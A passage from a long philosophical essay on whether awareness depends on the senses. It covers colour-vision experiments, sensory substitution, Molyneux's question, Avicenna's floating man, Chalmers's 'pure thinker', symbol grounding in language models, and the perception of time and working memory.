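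The monkeys had two advantages over these patients. Their cones were healthy, and their brains had compared signals from different cones since birth. In achromatopsia the cones are sparse and gradually die, and the gene may reach only some of the remaining ones. The brain also develops without working cones. DeMarco describes scans of 17 people with achromatopsia in which the area of visual cortex that normally serves the centre of the retina was inactive. It had not begun to process input from other parts of the eye, and it resembled the visual cortex of people born blind. ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* mentions another possibility, that rod signals interfere with those from the repaired cones.

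One of McKyton's four patients, a seven-year-old, improved more than the three adults. Red now looked lighter to this child, and other colours also looked closer to how people with ordinary vision see them. The young brain may adapt more easily, but this one child may also have had more surviving cones. So the evidence does not yet show how much of the remaining limit is in the eye and how much is in the brain.

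### A colour outside the natural range

Even three healthy types of cone never send the brain every combination of signals it could receive. The M cones' range of sensitivity lies between those of the S and L cones and overlaps with them completely, so any light that excites M cones also excites at least one of the other types. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by delivering light to M cones one at a time.

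The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each of five people's retinas and identified each cone's type. Each person then looked steadily at a target while an infrared camera tracked the eye's tiny movements. A green laser delivered about 100,000 small doses of light a second to chosen cones, filling a square a little less than twice as wide as the full moon looks. Aiming this single laser at different cones made the square look orange, yellow, green or blue-green. The researchers named the colour produced by stimulating only M cones "olo".

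The five people made 222 colour matches in all. They adjusted an ordinary light until it looked the same as the laser square, and could add white to either one. To match olo with the purest natural teal, every one of them had to add white to *olo*. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

| Light | L cones | M cones | S cones | M cones' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olo | 20 | 60 | 10 | 67% |
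| White added to it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| Purest natural teal | 30 | 70 | 20 | 58% |

The first two rows add up to the third, so olo with a little white looks like the teal. Without the white, M cones contribute a larger share of the signal than they do for any natural light of that hue. The olo produced in practice is also far from pure M-cone stimulation. Fong and colleagues estimate that the intended cells absorbed only about a third of the light the cones caught, and neighbouring cones absorbed the rest.

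As a control, the researchers made the doses land two cones away from their targets in some trials, mixed in at random. In those trials, the square went back to the laser's ordinary colour. People could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, but could only guess when the doses missed. Three of the five participants were among the paper's authors and the other two worked in a participating laboratory, but none of them knew which kind of trial they were in, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation.

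Evidently the brain can use this signal as soon as it arrives. The signal doesn't occur under ordinary light because the cones' sensitivities overlap. There was already a hint of this, because looking at strong red light tires the L cones and can briefly make a green seen afterwards look unusually vivid. Olo lasts longer, so Fong and colleagues could measure it.

Olo probably extends a familiar kind of content rather than adding a new one. People called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", and rated its saturation, or vividness, 4 out of 4. The purest natural lights of matching hue averaged 2.9. Someone who has seen pale, medium and strong teal can extrapolate towards olo, much as someone who knows many blues could probably picture one a little darker than any of them. Olo also lies in the same three-dimensional space as other colours, but further out.

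The participants had only ordinary colour names to choose from, and their scale ended at 4, so they had no way to report something off the scale. Their reports are therefore compatible with olo being new in kind, but these limits don't show that it is. A fourth dimension of colour would be a better candidate for a new kind of content. Fong and colleagues suggest using their system to imitate a retina in which some cones contain an extra pigment. People with three types of cone might then get four-cone signals, and unlike the monkeys, they could say what changed.

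### Seeing with the skin

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita fitted a dentist's chair with 400 small vibrators, which reproduced a video camera's picture coarsely on the sitter's back. Blind people learned to recognise everyday objects with it if they moved the camera themselves. With practice, they stopped noticing patterns on their skin and began to perceive objects in front of them. When someone else worked the zoom lens without warning, one man threw himself backwards to avoid an object that seemed to be coming at him, although the vibrators were behind him.

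Philosophers disagree about whether perception through the device is touch, sight or something else. In *Perception with Compensatory Devices* (2009), Malika Auvray and Erik Myin find that the usual ways of telling the senses apart give conflicting answers. The skin receives the vibrations, which suggests touch. But users learn the shapes and positions of distant objects, as they would by sight, and the pattern of vibrations expands when they approach something, as an image on the retina does. Auvray and Myin conclude that perception through the device is neither touch nor sight. They compare the device to pen and paper, which extend what people can do in arithmetic without being a better version of mental calculation.

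This seems right as a description of the skill, but it leaves open how using the device feels. Bach-y-Rita reported that some blind users were disappointed to feel no emotion when they "saw" their wives' faces. The device supplied the layout of the face, which is structural content, but it could not supply colour.

Some users do report visual experience. In 2010 Jamie Ward and Peter Meijer described two blind people who used a device that turns pictures into sound, with height as pitch and brightness as loudness. Both had once been able to see, and said that after months of use the sounds produced detailed visual experiences. One even saw colours, which presumably came from memory because the device did not transmit them. This supports the repaired version of the opening argument's second premise, in which the test is whether a mind has *ever* had the sense, or has got the required states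 from somewhere else.

Activity in the visual cortex doesn't guarantee an experience of seeing. In 2006 Ron Kupers and colleagues trained blind and sighted people to use a device that turned a camera's picture into tingling on the tongue. When they then stimulated the participants' visual cortex with magnetic pulses, some of the blind participants felt tingling on the tongue, but none of the sighted ones did. Whether the visual cortex produces a visual experience seems to depend partly on the inputs it has learned to process.

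Other devices supply information that no human sense provides. Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues (2005) built a belt ringed with vibrators, and the vibrator nearest to magnetic north always buzzed. Four people wore it for six weeks. Two said that their experience of space had changed in ways that went beyond feeling a buzz and working out where north was. However, they knew what the belt was supposed to do, so expectation may explain some of what they said.

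Frank Schumann and Kevin O'Regan found firmer evidence in 2017, using headphones that played a sound as if from the north. They made the sound shift by more or less than it should when the wearer turned. After brief training, this changed how far people felt they had turned, even with the sound off. The signal had changed a perception and not just a belief. But people already have a sense of turning, which comes mainly from the inner ear. So far there is better evidence that a compass signal can recalibrate familiar experiences than that it can create a new kind of experience.

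### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux asked Locke about a man born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man suddenly gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking?

Molyneux and Locke thought not, because the man would still have to learn how the feel of a corner goes with the look of one. Berkeley agreed, and held that sight and touch have no ideas in common. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought the man could work it out if someone told him that the two objects were the cube and the sphere, because a cube has eight distinct corners and a sphere has none, whether he sees them or touches them. In effect, Leibniz claimed that shape is structural content that touch and sight share.

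For centuries, surgeons have removed cataracts from people born with them, but early reports were anecdotal. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues carried out a careful test in India, published in 2011 as *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*. They tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of the operation that gave them useful sight. The patients examined a shape made of large toy bricks and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used touch for both steps, and 92% when they used sight for both. When they felt the shape first and then looked for it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

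The children could therefore see differences between the shapes almost at once, but could not tell which one they had felt. Those the researchers could retest did much better within days, which is probably too fast for the brain to have grown extensive new connections. This suggests that Locke was right about the first look, but that no lasting barrier separated sight from touch.

The philosopher John Schwenkler doubts that the experiment settles even the first part. The children may have matched one picture to another by its outline, without yet seeing either as a solid object. If so, they did not see a solid shape that they could compare with the one they had felt, and their failure is weak evidence about whether sight and touch share the idea of a cube. Schwenkler suggested using flat raised shapes, or letting the children see the objects move. It is also unclear whether Leibniz would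 have expected the children to succeed, since he had in mind an adult who was told what the objects were and had time to reason about them.

Some visual abilities appear without practice. Tapan Gandhi, Sinha and colleagues reported in 2015 that nine newly sighted children were immediately susceptible to two classic illusions, in which lines of equal length appear unequal because of the lines around them. Many people had thought that these illusions depend on years of looking at rooms and roads.

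We can't tell from these operations whether the experience of colour comes as readily, because many of the children already had some vision before surgery. Cataracts prevented them from seeing detailed shapes but let light through, so they could tell light from dark, and sometimes one colour from another.

Experiments with animals avoid both this problem and the long period of deprivation. Elisabetta Versace and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in complete darkness and let them spend a day with objects that were either smooth or bumpy. When the lights came on, chicks that had lived with smooth objects were more likely to approach a smooth one than chicks that had lived with bumpy ones. They connected touch with sight without ever having used the two together. Chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so their brains are unusually mature, and texture is simpler than the shape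 of a cube. Even so, part of the Indian patients' initial difficulty may have come from their eight or more years without clear vision rather than from a difference between what sight and touch can convey.

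## Whether a mind with no senses could think

The newly sighted children and the chicks already knew objects by touch, and people born blind can hear, touch and smell. A mind that had never had any senses would be a harder test of the view that awareness depends on them. Nobody has found such a mind, so philosophers have imagined one.

### The floating man

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) asked his readers to imagine being created by God all at once, fully developed and hovering in empty air. They would see nothing and feel no breeze, and no part of their bodies would touch any other part. Avicenna was sure that a person in this state would still affirm his own existence, although he would know nothing of his hands, his heart or his brain. If he imagined a hand, he would not think of it as part of himself.

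The story resembles Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, argue that Avicenna had a narrower aim. He had already argued that souls exist, because something must cause the activities of living bodies, and now he wanted to know what a soul is in itself. Aristotle had defined it as the "perfection" of a body, roughly what gives a body its powers, and Avicenna objected that this only relates the soul to something else. On Adamson and Benevich's reading, he held that a feature is essential to a thing only if nobody can grasp the thing without grasping that feature. People can understand what a triangle is without thinking of its sides as equal, so equal sides are not essential to triangles. The floating man grasps his soul without grasping any body, so a connection to a body is not essential to souls. Jari Kaukua (2020), in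 *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time*, disagrees and thinks Avicenna was asking whether the soul exists independently of the body.

Critics have long suspected a fallacy in Avicenna's floating man argument. Someone can be sure that Cicero existed and unsure whether Tully did, without realising that they were the same man. Likewise, the floating man might be a body without knowing it. Mahrad Almotahari replies in *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation* that Avicenna was talking about knowing a thing, which differs from knowing that something is so. If Lady Gaga had hidden her career from her father, he would still know Lady Gaga, because he knows his daughter. So if the floating man knows himself directly and doesn't know his body directly, he isn't his body. This repairs the logic, but it makes it harder to accept that he doesn't know his body directly. If he is a body, then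 he knows his body by knowing himself, even if he doesn't know it as a body.

Avicenna's starting point, that the floating man can think "I exist" while sensing nothing, is enough to show that thought doesn't require sensation. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a similar case in 1975. She imagined floating in a tank of tepid water, numb and unable to see, and telling herself "I won't let this happen again!" Unlike Avicenna, she concluded that "I" does not refer to anything, but she agreed that someone sensing nothing could still have the thought.

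Neither case involves a mind without senses. Anscombe imagines entering the tank after years of sensing things. The floating man could see if he had something to look at, and could feel his limbs if they touched each other. Chalmers points out that the floating man may also sense his posture and the inside of his body, and perhaps have mental images. The story suggests at most that a mind can think without *using* its senses.

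### Chalmers's pure thinker

In a lecture in January 2023, Chalmers first presented his own argument against the thesis that a being can think only if it can sense or once could. He calls a being that would refute this thesis a *pure thinker*. Such a being thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no imagery.

He sets a demanding test for having no senses. He counts a being as sensing if it has even one of the three marks of ordinary seeing: input, rich experience or an analogue format. Feeling one's own body also counts as sensing, but introspection does not.

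He then imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. No step of the usual proof depends on how anything looks, sounds or feels. The proof starts with any finite list of primes, such as 2, 3 and 5. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives 31. Dividing 31 by any number on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the prime factors of 31 must be missing from the list. The same method works on every finite list, so no such list contains all the primes.

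Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable at first sight is possible unless something defeats that appearance. A hidden essence could defeat it. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so water without hydrogen is impossible. Similarly, scientists might discover that all human thinking consists in some process that requires the senses. Someone could then say that the arithmetic machine isn't thinking, only doing something similar that Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that the concept of thinking is not tied so closely to human beings, since Martians who worked quite differently could still think. In any case, he says, a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

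He also considers several theories that might connect all thought to the senses or the world. Each has a weak form that applies only to some thoughts, so only its strong form, which applies to all thoughts, would rule out pure thinkers.

Weak concept empiricism is the view that some concepts consist partly of sensory experience or sensory representations. Chalmers accepts this for the concept *red*. Strong concept empiricism is the view that all concepts do, including *two*. Chalmers thinks the evidence on humans goes against the strong view, since the brain seems to use both sensory and non-sensory formats, and non-sensory formats seem especially important in mathematics. Even if the strong view were true of people, it might not be true of machines. Lawrence Barsalou, one of the strong view's leading defenders, allows that AI systems might have concepts in a non-sensory format.

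Externalism is the view that what people think about depends partly on their surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When people there say "water", they are thinking about XYZ, even if they are internally identical to people on Earth. This makes it plausible that nobody can have the concept *water* without some connection to water. A similar example is hard to construct for the concept *two*. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that someone who only half understands a word can borrow its meaning from other speakers, and this could happen even with "two". But a thinker who can borrow a concept in this way might also be able to have it without relying on other speakers.

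The body raises the same issue. People count on their fingers and use notebooks to remember things, so some human thinking may well include the body or even objects outside it. Chalmers and Andy Clark helped make the notebook example famous in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They argued that a notebook can play the same role as memory inside the head, so they took for granted that some thinking happens there.

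Chalmers calls these replies quick and far from conclusive, but they show that an opponent needs more than examples in which thought happens to involve the senses.

### What it could think, and its best thought about red

If pure thinkers are possible, they could think about more than arithmetic. Chalmers sees no reason why they couldn't have the concepts *I*, *think*, *and*, *exist* and *therefore*, so one of them could think "I think, therefore I am". It could also have the concepts *object*, *part*, *cause*, *law* and *truth*. With these it could wonder whether other thinkers exist, or suppose that something causes its thoughts. It could even form physical theories, if they were limited to the claim that certain quantities exist and obey certain equations. If it could introspect, it might notice patterns in its own thinking and develop a small science to explain them.

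Red is much harder for a mind with no senses to think about. Suppose such a mind hypothesises that some other minds have four experiences, W, X, Y and Z, arranged in a ring by similarity, roughly as red, yellow, green and blue are. The similarities don't determine which letter stands for red or which way round the other colours run, which leaves 4 × 2 = 8 possibilities.

More structure narrows these down. If W is the lightest of the four when each is at its most vivid, then W is yellow, and its opposite, Y, must be blue. That leaves two possibilities, since X and Z could be red and green or the other way round. If X is the experience usually caused by the longest light waves these minds can see, then X is red.

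The pure thinker's best thought about redness is therefore something like "the experience next to the lightest one in the ring that the longest waves cause". This description picks out the right experience, but the thinker, like Jackson's Mary before she leaves her room, knows the role that red plays without knowing how red looks. The thinker is worse off than Mary, who has good evidence for her beliefs about colour. Without input, it has no reason to prefer a ring of four experiences to a ring of nine.

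Chalmers thinks that, for the same reason, the thinker could not fully grasp the concepts *painful* and *loud*, and that without a body it could not fully grasp walking or dancing. It could understand space as a mathematical structure, but not as people perceive it, with things spread out in front of them. Time might be easier to understand, since an introspective thinker could notice one thought following another. It could not pick out an object as "that one there", because people ordinarily do this by perceiving the object. It could think of Barack Obama only as whoever fits a certain description.

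Nearly everything a mind with no senses could think about the world outside itself would be about structure, meaning how things relate to one another. This fits what people born blind know about colour.

A pure thinker might think without being aware of anything. Chalmers supposes that it would be conscious and that its reasoning would feel like something to it. Uriah Kriegel defends a similar idea with an imaginary case, Zoe, a mathematical genius who has no sensory experiences, pains, pleasures or emotions but still experiences her own thinking. Zoe had sensory experiences in the past, so she is not quite a pure thinker. Other philosophers believe that all conscious experience is sensory, and that what thinking seems to feel like comes from inner speech and images. Chalmers notes that pure thinkers could exist even if this were true, but their thinking would be unconscious. To refute the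 claim that a mind without senses has no awareness, we therefore need both Chalmers's conclusion that pure thinkers are possible and Kriegel's conclusion that thinking can be conscious without sensory experience.

### The case that thought needs grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the best-known argument on the other side. He asks how someone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. This would be difficult for an English speaker, though code-breakers have managed similar feats by relying on a language they already knew and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a *first* language, because each string of meaningless marks would lead only to another.

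In his solution, a mind first forms copies of what reaches its senses, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns to detect the features that distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" becomes the name of that category. Once it has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in its senses this way, it can learn what "zebra" means from a definition, without ever having seen a zebra.

Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, gives a rough idea of how much grounding a language would need. Take a tiny dictionary with four entries:

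- big: not small
- small: not big
- giant: very big
- tiny: very small

Nobody could learn these words from the dictionary alone, because "big" and "small" define each other. But someone who learned either of them from experience could work out the other three. Harnad and his colleagues looked for the smallest set of words in real dictionaries that could define all the rest, and found that about 1,000 would be enough. Harnad thinks language models have not grounded any of them in experience. The models' definitions can teach people new words, as a dictionary can, but only because the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the definitions have senses.

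This is a serious problem for a mind that is supposed to know what horses are, but less clearly one for arithmetic. Harnad himself says that words such as "if" need no grounding, because formal rules govern their use and they refer to nothing in the world. *Prime* seems closer to "if" than to "horse". Someone who can say what makes a number prime, test new numbers and follow the proof above seems to understand the concept, and it is hard to see what perception would add. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general version of this reply, which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made in 2022. They hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts.

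Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz would deny that a mind with no senses could understand even logical words such as "not". On Barsalou's theory, people think by partly re-running the brain processes they use to perceive and act. Thinking about a horse, for example, reuses some of the processes involved in seeing one. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) describes some evidence for this from experiments in which people read sentences while preparing a movement that they sometimes had to cancel at the last moment. They cancelled it more slowly when the sentence was negative, so understanding "not" seems to use some of the same brain processes as holding back a movement.

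But the brain may use that machinery without needing it. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, distinguish three possibilities: re-running sensory and motor processes might be necessary for thinking with concepts, merely helpful, or neither. They also explain why each is hard to rule out. People born without hands understand other people's hand movements well, so they don't need to re-run their own. But they have seen hands, and may re-run that experience instead. A defender of strong concept empiricism can always point to another sense that still works.

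Only a case of a person with no senses at all could rule out this reply, and Chalmers knows of none. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, could feel, taste and smell, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks that a human who had never had any senses would very probably never learn to think.

Even if human brains need sensory input to develop, it wouldn't follow that thoughts themselves have sensory components. Imagine a mathematician who has lost every sense and all mental imagery but can still do arithmetic, and suppose that an exact copy of her comes into existence by chance. The philosopher Peter Unger discussed such cases in 1966. The copy has never sensed anything, yet its brain does everything hers does. If it can think, then thinking doesn't strictly require a history of sensing. Someone who believes that all thoughts get their content from past contact with the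 world would deny that the copy can think.

The most worrying objection to Chalmers is that what seems conceivable may not be possible. A largest prime number may seem conceivable to someone who doesn't know the proof that there isn't one. And when people imagine Chalmers's arithmetic machine, they may picture it producing the right symbols and then supply the meaning themselves, which is the mistake Harnad warns about. Chalmers can fairly answer that his opponents have no comparable proof that a pure thinker is impossible. That makes it reasonable to assume by default that pure thinkers are possible, but it doesn't establish that they are.

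### What language adds

A language model receives text from outside and produces more text. Whether receiving text counts as a sense depends on how we define sensing. Text is not in an analogue format, and there is no clear reason to think that it comes with rich sensory experience. But Chalmers's generous definition requires only one mark of sensing, and input from outside is enough, so under it language models have a sense and are not pure thinkers. Under stricter definitions they might be pure thinkers, if they think at all.

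Chalmers finds it more useful to imagine a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. Language would give it evidence, so it would now have a reason to prefer a ring of four colours to a ring of nine. It could notice patterns in the messages it received, form theories about what produced them, and learn mathematics and history from what others told it.

Language would also let the thinker/talker think about particular things. Most people who think about Obama have never met him. They picked up his name from others, in a chain that leads back to him, and Chalmers sees no reason why a thinker/talker could not do the same. It could even use another speaker's "that" to refer to something. If a speaker looks at a stranger and says "That person is hungry", the thinker/talker can reply "Then give that person some food" and mean the stranger. It still would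 not fully grasp *red*, because learning the word from others would not show it what red looks like.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to say. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they take to be the link between words and what speakers use them to convey.

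Current language models can readily give advice about bears. Bender and Koller could say that this is because the models have read a great many accounts of bears, whereas the octopus had seen only two people's messages. But they would then be conceding that enough text can supply much of what the octopus lacked. Their stronger claim, that even perfect answers would not mean anything, depends on whether borrowing words from a community is enough to refer to things, not on how well models perform. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Ellie Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that it is too early to rule models out for lack of grounding, and that researchers should settle the matter by studying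 models' internal representations.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a purely digital agent could be intelligent without a body, but not without some connection to an environment. One reason it gives is that motivation requires comparing the current state with a desired one, and a system that only manipulates symbols has no way to value one state over another. This may be true of agents that act in the world, but it is less convincing for a pure thinker trying to prove a theorem, since both its current state (no proof yet) and the one it wants are states of its own thinking.

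### Whether pictures give a machine more than data

Chalmers is cautious about attributing sight to models that accept pictures as well as text. Pictures are a form of input, but the models already had input in the form of text. Image files are usually digital, so they don't clearly supply an analogue format. The remaining question is whether a model has sensory experience, which depends partly on whether it is conscious at all.

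He adds that it would be odd if a model gained a sensory concept of red from a picture but not from the same data typed out as text. A small colour picture, 100 dots wide and 100 high, is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each dot. Anyone could type those numbers out, and a powerful enough model might process both versions equally well.

Chalmers considers three answers. Perhaps neither version can give a model sensory concepts or experiences. Perhaps both can, in which case even a text-only model could sense something. Or perhaps only the picture can, because pictures and text play different roles inside the system. He tentatively prefers the second answer, because handling a picture's numbers so skilfully might itself count as a kind of sensing.

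That seems too generous if sensing is supposed to include experience. If someone read all 30,000 numbers aloud to a blind woman, she could, with enough patience, work out where the red dots were, but she would not see them. Chalmers has a partial answer, because human brains process spoken numbers and light in completely different ways and a model might not. So we can't conclude from her case that a model lacks the experience, only that having the data and being able to reason about them is not enough to produce it in the one kind of mind we know to be conscious.

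Other recent work focuses on understanding, which is easier to test. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) treats understanding as a matter of degree and assumes that current ways of adding pictures and other inputs produce only a shallow kind. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares language to a codebook whose words point to what a system can look up in its own perception. The system loses whatever it can't look up. On this view, a camera would give a model something for the word "red" to point to. The model could then sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones without anyone describing them, though a simple colour sensor can do that too.

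## Short-term memory and the awareness of change

Chalmers's arithmetic machine needs memory, but no senses, to prove that there are infinitely many primes. It has to keep its list of primes while it multiplies them together, and keep the result while it checks the remainders. Hearing a tune also takes memory, because the notes sound one after another.

### What a creature must keep to hear a tune

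In a single octave, C is lower than E, and E is lower than G. A tune rises when it goes from C to E and falls when it goes from G to E. A creature without retention is in the same state when E sounds in either tune, so it cannot hear E as a rise in one and a fall in the other. A trace showing only that *some* note had come before wouldn't help, since it would be the same after C as after G.

The creature doesn't need much storage. Recording one note from a scale of twelve takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and a creature that keeps only the previous note can tell whether each step rises or falls, however long the tune is. Keeping a whole tune of eight notes takes

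8 × log₂ 12 ≈ 28.7 bits

There are about 430 million such tunes, ignoring rhythm. Since 28 on-off switches have only about 268 million settings, the creature would need 29.

The trace could be lingering brain activity rather than anything like a recording. The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), thought that every stimulus leaves activity in the brain that takes seconds to fade, so the response to one note overlaps with the response to the next. This would explain why people can sometimes take in the meaning of a sound several seconds after it has stopped, but not after a minute.

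### Why storage is not enough

Storing the notes of a tune isn't enough to hear it, since a tape recorder stores every note and presumably hears nothing. James argued that even hearing the notes one after another doesn't amount to experiencing their order: "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." He quoted the psychologist Wilhelm Volkmann, who pointed out that if a mind thinks of one thing and then another, neither thought includes the fact that one came after the other. To be aware of that fact, the mind has to represent both things at once.

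The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) illustrates the point with ten people standing beside a tennis court with their eyes shut. Each in turn opens their eyes for an instant. Together they see ten successive moments of the game, but nobody sees the ball move. One person who had the same ten glimpses, with nothing connecting them, wouldn't see it move either.

If a listener still heard the first note while the second sounded, they would hear a chord, as the philosopher Christoph Hoerl notes in *Time Perception* (2026). So the first note has to affect what the listener hears without seeming to sound now.

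### Three accounts of experienced time

Philosophers disagree about how this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their theories into three main types:

- On the *cinematic* account, experience is a series of momentary snapshots, none of which contains any change.
- On the *retentional* account, each experience is momentary too, but it represents the last second or so as well as the present.
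- On the *extensional* account, an experience itself lasts for a short time, so it can contain a change from beginning to end.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held a cinematic view, on which people see only where a moving body is now and remember where it was before. This view is simple, but watching a car turn a corner seems very different from seeing a stationary car and remembering that it was somewhere else. The case of LM, a patient who lost the ability to see motion after brain damage, illustrates the difference. She had trouble pouring tea because the liquid looked frozen and she couldn't see it rise. When people spoke, their lips seemed to hop up and down. She could evidently still notice that things had changed position, so if seeing motion were no more than that, it would be hard to say what she had lost.

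Robin Le Poidevin has suggested a way to defend the cinematic account. After someone stares at a waterfall, part of the bank beside it seems to flow upwards without seeming to get any higher. The brain may therefore have one mechanism that produces an impression of motion and another that tracks position. A snapshot could include the impression of motion without including any earlier position, and LM may have lost the mechanism that produces this impression.

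An experiment by Laurent Demany and Christophe Ramos (2005) suggests that this might also work for hearing, where it is less obvious. They played chords of several pure tones, which blended so well that listeners could not pick out the individual tones, and followed each chord with a single tone. Listeners were poor at judging whether that tone had been in the chord. But when it was slightly higher or lower than one of the chord's tones, they could readily hear a shift up or down. They seem to have heard a shift from a tone they had not heard separately, so the brain must have kept that tone even though they could not bring it to mind.

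The German philosophers Franz Brentano and Edmund Husserl developed retentional accounts. According to Husserl, when someone listening to the notes C, D and E hears E, they have an impression of E, a retention of D as just past and of C as slightly further past, and some expectation of what comes next. Retention in this sense is part of hearing the tune, unlike remembering it the next morning. Because the earlier notes are presented *as past*, the listener doesn't hear all three as a chord. But Hoerl points out that people seem to hear a tune rising *now*, whereas on this account much of the rise seems to be over already.

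The extensional account, which the psychologist William Stern defended in 1897, avoids this problem. On this account, hearing a rise takes as long as the rise itself, so no part of the experience has to represent the past. But it is hard to explain why the successive parts form a single experience when ten people's successive glimpses of a tennis match do not.

The extensional account doesn't remove the need for retention. The process of going through C and then E differs from the process of going through G and then E, even if a creature without retention ends up in the same state. If a process can count as an internal state, the creature's states do differ as the tune differs. But at no moment could the creature do, think or report anything different as a result, so its awareness could not use the difference. An extensional theorist could say that the parts of an experience belong together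 because the earlier ones affect the later ones, but that effect would be a form of retention. The cinematic account doesn't remove the need for storage either, because a mechanism that detects motion has to compare signals from different times. The three accounts therefore disagree about whether the past appears in experience, but on all of them the brain must keep some information about the past.

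### How long the present lasts

The *specious present*, a term in use since James's day, is the short stretch of time that people seem to perceive directly. James thought it covered a dozen seconds at most. Hoerl reports more recent estimates of two to three seconds, based on several kinds of evidence. People reproduce intervals accurately up to about that length and less accurately beyond it. They group the beats of a metronome into units of about that length, and lines of poetry in different cultures tend to take about that long to say. This agreement suggests a single mechanism but doesn't prove there is one.

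People also cannot perceive changes that happen too quickly, and the limit differs between the senses. James reports that the physiologist Sigmund Exner could hear two clicks as separate when they were two thousandths of a second apart. Two sparks side by side had to be about 44 thousandths of a second apart before he could see that one followed the other. Some changes that people can hear are therefore much too fast for them to see. This is only a limit on the amount of change people can see, since they can see slower changes perfectly well.

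James also imagined a creature that perceives the last few seconds but can never recall anything older. It would hear a tune rise and fall, because awareness of change needs only a very short memory, but it could not remember how the tune began. People with severe amnesia come fairly close to this.

### How much people can hold at once

In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), the psychologist George Sperling tested whether people see more than they can report. When he flashed a dozen letters for a twentieth of a second, people could name only four or five but insisted they had seen more. He couldn't check this by asking for all the letters, because people might forget some while naming the others. So he used the method of a school exam, which tests a sample of what students know without telling them the questions too far in advance.

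In one version, the letters were in three rows of four. Just after they had disappeared, a high, medium or low tone told the person which row to report. People could name about three of the four letters in whichever row the tone picked out. They had no way of knowing beforehand which row that would be, so about three letters must have been available from every row:

3 rows × 3 letters = 9 letters

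This is about twice as many as they could name when asked for all of them. The advantage shrank as Sperling delayed the tone and, according to Hanover College's summary, disappeared at a delay of about half a second. Psychologists now call the short-lived store that holds the letters *iconic memory*.

*Working memory*, which keeps a few items available for current thought and action, lasts longer but holds less. In 1956 George Miller estimated its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for about four. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, Cowan's figure applies when people can get little help from grouping the items or from long-term memory. Grouping lets people remember much more. For someone who knows the abbreviations, the nine letters FBICIABBC are only three items. James describes a nineteenth-century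 experiment in which people listened to series of identical clicks and tried to recognise each series when it was repeated. They could recognise series of up to 16 clicks if they grouped them in pairs, and up to 40 if they grouped them in fives or eights.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a widely shared view that people have a fixed supply of attention, enough to keep only a few items active, and contrasts it with Alan Baddeley's view that the limits come from several specialised stores. Klaus Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit is on keeping track of which item goes where. He asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very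 rarely one that hadn't been on it, so they had remembered the words but mixed up their positions.

This kind of mistake would ruin a tune. If a tune uses eight different notes from the twelve-note scale, once each, there are 495 possible sets of notes and 40,320 ways to order each set. It takes about 9 bits to record the set and about 15 to record the order. Someone who remembered all the notes but none of the order would therefore lose most of the information in the tune.

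### Whether experience holds more than working memory

The philosopher Ned Block thinks Sperling's results show that people experience more than working memory can hold. *Understanding visual consciousness in autism spectrum disorders* explains his distinction between two kinds of consciousness. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if it is an experience. It is *access conscious* if the person can use what it represents in reasoning, reporting and deciding what to do. Sperling's participants said they saw all the letters, and they could report most of any row he chose, but their working memory could hold only about four letters. Block concludes that they experienced the other letters too, so experience "overflows" access.

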